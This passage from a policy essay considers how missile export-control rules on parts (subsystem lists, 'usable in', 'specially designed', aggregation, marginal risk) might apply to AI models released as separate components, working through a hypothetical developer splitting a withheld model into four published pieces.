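SB 1047 had no such exemption, and its critics thought it would damage open development. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, objected to its requirement that developers be able to shut down their models, arguing that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that might disappear. The final bill limited the requirement to models and derivatives under the developer's control, which answered part of her concern. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. That criticism applies to every threshold based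 on computing power, and it matters for components because they usually take much less computing to train than a complete model.

The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its rules, and its recitals say that open-source software and models help research, innovation and economic growth. The recitals also say that published weights may reveal little about the training data, so open developers must still publish a summary of it. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

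This is a better compromise than an unlimited exemption, since developers of most open models could keep their lighter duties. It does not solve the problem of components, because systemic risk is a property of a whole model. If a developer publishes one expert from a private model with systemic risk, the developer keeps its full duties for the whole model, but the Act leaves unclear whether any of them apply to the expert as a separate release.

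## Applying the parts rules to separately released model components

The export rules on parts offer several approaches to a model released in pieces where AI law is unclear. These approaches give very different results when applied to the same hypothetical release.

### A withheld model and four published pieces

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a general model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, decides that it is too dangerous to publish, and then publishes four pieces of it separately.

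| Piece | Training operations | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Language core | 7 × 10^25 | Reads and writes text, and works on its own |
| Image encoder | 1 × 10^25 | Turns pictures into numbers |
| Tool-use adapter | 1 × 10^25 | Makes the core better at operating other programs |
| Expert modules and their router | 3 × 10^25 | Add specialised knowledge; the router is a small network that chooses which experts handle each token |

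The four pieces account for all the training:

*(7 + 1 + 1 + 3) × 10^25 = 1.2 × 10^26*

The developer keeps one small item private, the connecting layer that passes the encoder's output to the core. Training that layer took too few operations to affect the total.

Suppose the developer's country requires a licence to publish any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but has no rule about parts. The largest of the four pieces is 30% below the limit, so the developer can publish all of them without a licence.

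### A list of complete subsystems

The government could copy the missile regime and list the main sections of a model by name, each with its own limit. Suppose it listed language cores trained with more than 5 × 10^25 operations and sets of experts trained with more than 2 × 10^25. The developer would then need licences for the core and the experts, whatever else it published, but not for the encoder or the adapter.

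This list would also cover too much, because a language core is already a complete model, whereas a rocket stage cannot function as a missile on its own. Listing the core would in effect halve the limit for text models. Another company would also need a licence to publish an ordinary text model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations, even though the general limit is 10^26.

Files are also much easier to split than hardware. A rocket engine cut in half no longer works, but the developer could split the core into two files, each representing 3.5 × 10^25 operations, and a short program could rejoin them exactly. The government would have to add a rule covering pieces of listed components.

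### A control on whatever joins the pieces

The missile regime puts software that coordinates a missile's subsystems in its top tier. The nearest equivalents in a model are the connecting layer, the router and any program written to run the pieces together. Under a similar control, the developer would need a licence for the router but not for the core, the encoder or the adapter. The developer could also publish the experts without the router and leave users to train a new router.

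The control might affect programmers with no connection to the developer. Many people use programs that can run many kinds of models. The phrase "specially designed or modified" would normally exclude these programs, but a volunteer who adapted one to run the developer's experts would have modified it for a controlled model.

A control on the joining piece is useful only if that piece is hard to make, and recent experiments suggest that it often isn't. In *Are All Models Multimodal?*, Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues (2026) connected a speech encoder to a language model with 4 billion parameters. They left both unchanged and trained a single layer between them on 960 hours of recorded speech. The layer had 1.98 million parameters, about 0.05% as many as the language model.

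The combination got 2.98% of words wrong on clear recordings and 7.31% on harder ones. The encoder's own decoder, which turns its output into text, got 4.05% and 8.36% wrong. The comparison favors the new layer, because its training recordings came from the same collection as the test recordings and the original decoder's did not. The combination was still accurate enough for practical use.

In the same experiments, the researchers also tried to move a finished speech connector to a second language model by using a "bridge" between the two models. All 113 versions in which the bridge had never been exposed to audio failed, and none of their 628,167 transcriptions had an error rate below 50%. A bridge trained on the connector's output worked well, but it needed transcribed recordings and access to the second model's weights, as a new connector would.

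A user therefore cannot simply reuse a connecting layer made for other models. But in the hypothetical case, anyone who downloads the core and the encoder can train a new one on captioned pictures. Kielian and colleagues tested only speech, though they cite earlier work in which a single trained layer let an unchanged language model describe images. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) also reports that a light layer can join different vision models, although naive methods fail.

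Routers can also be trained with little data. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) trained separate experts for mathematics, coding, tool use and safety, and added them to a model with 7 billion parameters. They then trained only the router, using 5% of the fine-tuning data. The combined model scored 49.1 on average across seven kinds of test, compared with 31.3 for the original model and 50.5 for one retrained on everything.

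In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) skipped that last step. Each expert came with its own section of the router, so a user could add or remove experts without further training. But they had trained every expert alongside the same public model so that it would fit. Experts trained without this shared model diverged too much to merge easily. Pieces are therefore most likely to join with little extra work if they were made to work together, as the developer's four pieces were.

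### "Usable in"

The missile regime's broadest test would cover all four pieces, because each is suitable for a model above the limit. It would still cover the encoder if the developer claimed to have intended it for a photo album.

The test would also cover many harmless components. Kielian and colleagues made their simple layer work with all six pairings of two speech encoders and three language models. If a small speech encoder can be attached to almost any language model, it is probably usable in a controlled one, so a subtitling company would need a licence to publish it. The missile annex avoids this problem for gyroscopes by adding a technical limit, and an AI list would need something similar.

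Officials would also have to decide how well a combination must work. The weakest of the six pairings got about one word in six wrong on the harder recordings. That error rate might be acceptable for searching an archive but not for taking a pilot's spoken commands.

### "Specially designed", with and without exceptions

Under the missile regime's narrow definition, a part is specially designed for a controlled item only if it has no other use. All four pieces would fall outside this definition because each has a use in an uncontrolled model. The core works alone, and the encoder could sort photographs. The adapter needs the core, but together they account for only 8 × 10^25 operations. The experts and the core total exactly 10^26, which does not exceed the limit.

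The US definition would cover all four components as parts for a controlled model unless an exception released them. The exception for equivalent parts would release the encoder if the developer already sold a photo-search product containing it. The core, the adapter and the experts could qualify as developed for both controlled and uncontrolled products, but only if records made during their development supported this.

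A developer that planned from the start to publish its model in pieces could write those records in advance, while one that made the same pieces but decided to publish them later might have no suitable records. The exception would therefore favour the company that had planned to avoid the limit, much as it might now help the sellers of the Indian press panel.

Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, suggests looking for evidence of purpose in how developers prepare their data. Raw data reveals little, but how people select and label it reflects what they want the model to do. If the developer had trained its adapter on thousands of labelled attacks on computer networks, an official could reasonably infer an intended use. Brockmann accepts that this approach works better for specialised models than for general products, which arms makers may also buy off the shelf.

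### The principal element rule

The EU's principal element rule applies to a controlled component inside an uncontrolled product, so it would not affect the four pieces unless the government had already listed at least one of them.

If the core is listed and a hospital supplier combines it with the encoder to make a medical assistant, the core is almost certainly the principal element, because it accounts for seven-eighths of the training operations, and the assistant needs a licence. If only the experts were listed, a product made from the experts and the core would be harder to classify, because the experts account for 30% of the training operations. Officials would also have to consider the value of the components and the know-how in them, which training operations measure only roughly.

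The rule's other condition, that someone could feasibly remove the component, would usually be easy to meet, because a user can copy a file out of a product in seconds. Even if the adapter were merged into the core, anyone with the original core could recover the changes by subtracting its weights from those of the merged version.

The rule would still not cover the case that worries the government, in which a user downloads several uncontrolled pieces and combines them. It would also apply to a medical assistant that might be no more dangerous than the core already on the internet.

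### Adding up the training

An aggregation rule would count the training of all the pieces together. The US and EU controls on computers already do something like this for processor boards, by counting the largest combination that the design allows:

| Combination | Total operations | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Core, encoder and adapter | 9 × 10^25 | No |
| Core and experts | 10^26 | No |
| Core, experts and adapter | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
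| All four pieces | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |

The developer would need a licence to publish the full set, but would not need one to publish everything except the experts. It might then let a subsidiary publish the experts a year later. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover affiliated companies and earlier releases.

Even then it would miss combinations of pieces from unrelated developers. If a university published a similar set of experts for the core, its release alone would be below the limit. Counting the core as part of that release would mean that anyone who published a small improvement to a large public model could need a licence.

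The number of training operations is also a poor guide to what a combined model can do. Morrison and colleagues tried averaging the weights of separately trained models instead of using a router. One averaged model scored 6.5, far below the original model's 31.3, but an aggregation rule would still count all of its extra training.

### What a regulator would have to find out

| Rule | Evidence needed | Where to get it |
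|---|---|---|
| List of complete subsystems | The type of component and the operations used to train it | The developer's training records |
| Control on joining pieces | What the layer or program connects | Usually the published files |
| "Usable in" | A test of the component in a controlled model, with an agreed pass mark | The regulator's own tests, if it has access to such a model |
| "Specially designed" with exceptions | Plans, contracts and design papers from the time of training | The developer's files |
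| Principal element rule | The value of each component and the know-how in it | The product's maker and its suppliers |
| Aggregation | Related releases, their training totals and which of them work together | The developer and its affiliates, with compatibility tests |

Training an adapter requires running the core repeatedly, so most of the adapter's 10^25 training operations take place inside the core. A rule would have to specify whether training records should count those operations toward the adapter or the core. Otherwise, developers would choose whichever suited them.

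An AI regulator would in one way have an easier job than the officials who studied photographs of Pakistan's missile crates, because it could require a copy of every piece before publication, put the pieces together and test the result without damaging anything. Testing would work best for the "usable in" and aggregation rules, which depend on what the pieces can do together.

### Copies, buyers and published files

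The comparison with hardware is weaker once a component is published. India's seven Russian rocket stages allowed it at most seven flights, but one downloaded encoder can serve any number of models. The quantity limits that governments attach to guidance sets and spare gyroscopes would therefore have no effect on a published component. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adds that users can change the weights and pass them on without the developer seeing it.

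The missile regime treats a finished product differently from the ability to copy it, but published weights provide both. Like a finished engine, they work without revealing everything about how the maker produced them. They also let the recipient make perfect copies, which the regime's rules on factories and replicas are meant to prevent.

A developer that posts a file online has no particular buyer, so nobody signs an end-use statement or promises not to pass the file on. A catch-all control usually depends on what the seller knows about the buyer, and the developer knows nothing about who downloads the file. The developer could check everyone who asks for the file, but then it would no longer be publishing it in the usual sense.

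Most export rules on software and technology also exempt what is already public, so a developer could avoid the parts rules by publishing the parts. To control open releases, the government would have to require permission to publish.

China appears to be moving in that direction. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A week later, ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cited an account affiliated with state television as saying that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad.

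The Chinese draft covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not offering access to models online. A model could therefore need permission because of one technology inside it, much as a computer can need an American licence because of one chip. The American directive on Anthropic's models, by contrast, restricted online access. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that foreign customers regained access to the more widely used of the two models on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

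### Looking for a guidance set among the pieces

Controls on missile parts work best when a part is essential and few countries can make it. A guidance set meets both conditions. The router and the connecting layer meet only the first, because they are easy to replace. The tool-use adapter may be replaceable too. When Morrison and colleagues added a tool-use expert, trained only by fine-tuning on examples, the model's tool-use score rose from 19.9 to 45.8.

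The language core is the most expensive piece to reproduce, but users may not need that particular core. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the capable models anyone can download. The paper cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best private ones in cyber capabilities. A core better than all of these would be scarce, but perhaps for less than a year, whereas India needed two decades to replace the withheld rocket know-how.

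A developer might also make a component scarce on purpose. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes GRAM, a method that adds small modules to a model and directs training on a sensitive subject, such as cybersecurity, into its own module. A developer can then switch modules on for some users and off for others. The researchers tested models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

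*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes something similar for already trained models. Its method, REX, moves hazardous knowledge into new experts, which the developer removes before publishing the rest of the model. Some of the knowledge stays behind, so the developer also has to apply light "unlearning", which is further training meant to erase it.

In the hypothetical case, the developer could use such a method to publish its core and most of its experts while withholding one on dangerous biology. That expert would be the closest equivalent to a guidance set. But Shi and colleagues designed their system so that outsiders could train new experts for a public model, and someone with the right biological data might train a replacement. Withholding the expert would therefore limit access to its capability only while the data or the skill to use it remained scarce.

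### Who has proposed export rules for models

*Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper on AI for military surveillance and targeting, argued that AI consists of familiar subsystems, many already under some form of control, and that new export controls should likewise concentrate on training data and the people who label it. Such controls would help with specialised systems whose makers collect their own data, but less with a general model trained on public text.

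Brockmann proposes adding specific sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition, to the Wassenaar or EU lists. The entries would include technical parameters to help exporters classify models and training data. He also wants governments to explain when a model counts as "specially designed or modified" and which military uses of AI, such as fully autonomous weapons, should trigger controls. For unlisted models, he suggests wider controls on exports to risky destinations and users.

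These proposals suit private transfers better than open releases. An arms company that sends a targeting model to a foreign customer has a contract and a known buyer, and existing export law can deal with both. A developer that posts a general image encoder has no contract or known buyer. SIPRI notes that even private transfers are hard to detect when nothing physically crosses a border.

Some papers consider the international export control regimes as models for agreements on AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats Wassenaar as a possible starting point for controlling computing power, but argues that a much stronger system would be needed. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) notes that Wassenaar has no formal inspection or enforcement powers. If one member required licences for open releases and another did not, developers could publish from the second, and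 users everywhere could download the release.

In the United States, the argument in 2026 has been mainly about Chinese models. Tech Policy Press reports that some administration officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table". Lawfare, a website on national security law, reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions. The article criticises both sides for arguing in absolutes and calls for "component-by-component scrutiny" of the risks.

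The campaign may have affected American models too. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the government's voluntary safety review of advanced models would not apply to open-weight models from US companies. Tech Policy Press attributes this partly to lobbying by Nvidia and the new Little Tech Association, and argues that the review should cover open models. That seems right, because a review before release is the government's last chance to act, and it does not have to lead to a ban.

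### Objections to an export regime for open models

An article in Just Security, another American site on law and policy, argues that export controls would end open access by forcing developers to check their users' identities. It adds that the controls would do little about misuse at home, and that foreign buyers could get around them through theft or middlemen, as they have with chips. It argues instead for assessing each model separately. Developers would limit the most dangerous models, such as those able to help design biological weapons, to vetted researchers and leave the others open.

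A second article in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that the United States can stay ahead by denying its best models to rivals. This objection applies mainly to controls meant to preserve an American lead. If a government withheld a biology expert module to keep it from terrorists, the size of that lead would matter less.

A licence requirement for publication could also raise constitutional problems in the United States. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. If a model were released in parts, a court might also have to consider whether a router or an encoder, which cannot produce a sentence alone, deserves the same protection as a complete language model.

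*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness based on risk assessments instead of all-or-nothing release. It finds no widely adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model. Under a tiered system, the hypothetical developer might publish the encoder, offer the core to registered researchers and keep the experts private. The regulator would still need a way to judge what each component adds.

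### Judging a release by what it adds

Many researchers favour comparing a new model with what people can already use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the difference "marginal risk". For a component, the comparison could be written as:

*added risk = risk from the public pieces plus the new one − risk from the public pieces alone*

This approach improves on a fixed list because it can account for comparable components that are already available. If anyone can download several encoders at least as good as the hypothetical one, withholding it prevents very little harm, even though "usable in" would cover it. The draft US law on chipmaking equipment includes a similar test of whether China can already make a component.

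In tests before its release in August 2025, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best private model on practical troubleshooting in biology, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Two Chinese open models did about as well, so on this measure gpt-oss added little to what was already public. But the best models were within five points of the estimated score of a human expert, so a release that adds little can still leave a dangerous ability available to everyone.

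Separate releases make this problem worse. Suppose a regulator scores dangerous ability on a scale of 100, and the best system that anyone can build from public pieces scores 60. The regulator permits any release that adds no more than 5 points. These figures are invented:

| Release | Score before | Score after | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language core | 60 | 64 | 4 |
| Experts and router | 64 | 68 | 4 |
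| Image encoder | 68 | 70 | 2 |
| Tool-use adapter | 70 | 73 | 3 |

Each piece passes on its own, but together the pieces add 13 points. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can add up this way over successive releases. The regulator could prevent this by measuring all of the developer's releases from the same starting score. The experts would then bring the total increase to 8 points, and the regulator would refuse them.

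The order of release also matters. If the developer published the adapter first, it would add nothing, because nobody would have a core to attach it to. Publishing the core next would add both its own 4 points and the adapter's 3, so the core would fail. A regulator should therefore also test a component in combination with the developer's private pieces, and ask which of those the developer plans to publish.

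*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends retesting affected components after a material change in the model's design, tool use or method of release. It also says that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with what is already available. Without such comparisons, developers can claim that a release adds little risk when there is not much evidence either way. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also describes the extra risk from open models as still unclear.

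### Open components in research and competition

The experiments on joining models give a reason to release components openly. Kielian and colleagues used six language models from four families and two speech encoders, and they needed the weights to train their connecting layers. If developers had offered these models only as online services, the researchers could not have learned that connecting layers fail outside their training conditions. Regulators would need such results to write a sensible rule on joining components.

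Separate components can also let organisations cooperate without sharing private data. A hospital that cannot legally release its patient records could train an expert alongside a public model and contribute only the expert. A data owner could also withdraw its expert later. Shi and colleagues simulated this arrangement with seven collections of data, including news, code and academic papers, and their combined system improved on the public model by 41% on average across 31 tasks. Owners with sensitive data might still need extra privacy protection, because weights can reveal something about the data they were trained on.

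Smaller companies benefit when they can replace one component instead of retraining the whole model. Morrison and colleagues could upgrade their coding expert by retraining only that expert and the router. Tech Policy Press argues that open weights promote competition by letting businesses adapt models for specialised uses. Requiring a licence for every component would burden these businesses most, since a large developer can make all its own parts and keep them private.

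Vetted access would preserve some of the research, but it would do less for competition, because a start-up building on a restricted core would need permission from a regulator or from a developer that may be its rival. Restricting a component that has good public substitutes would hinder research and competition for almost no gain in safety. The case for withholding a component is much stronger when it supplies a dangerous ability that no combination of public components can match.
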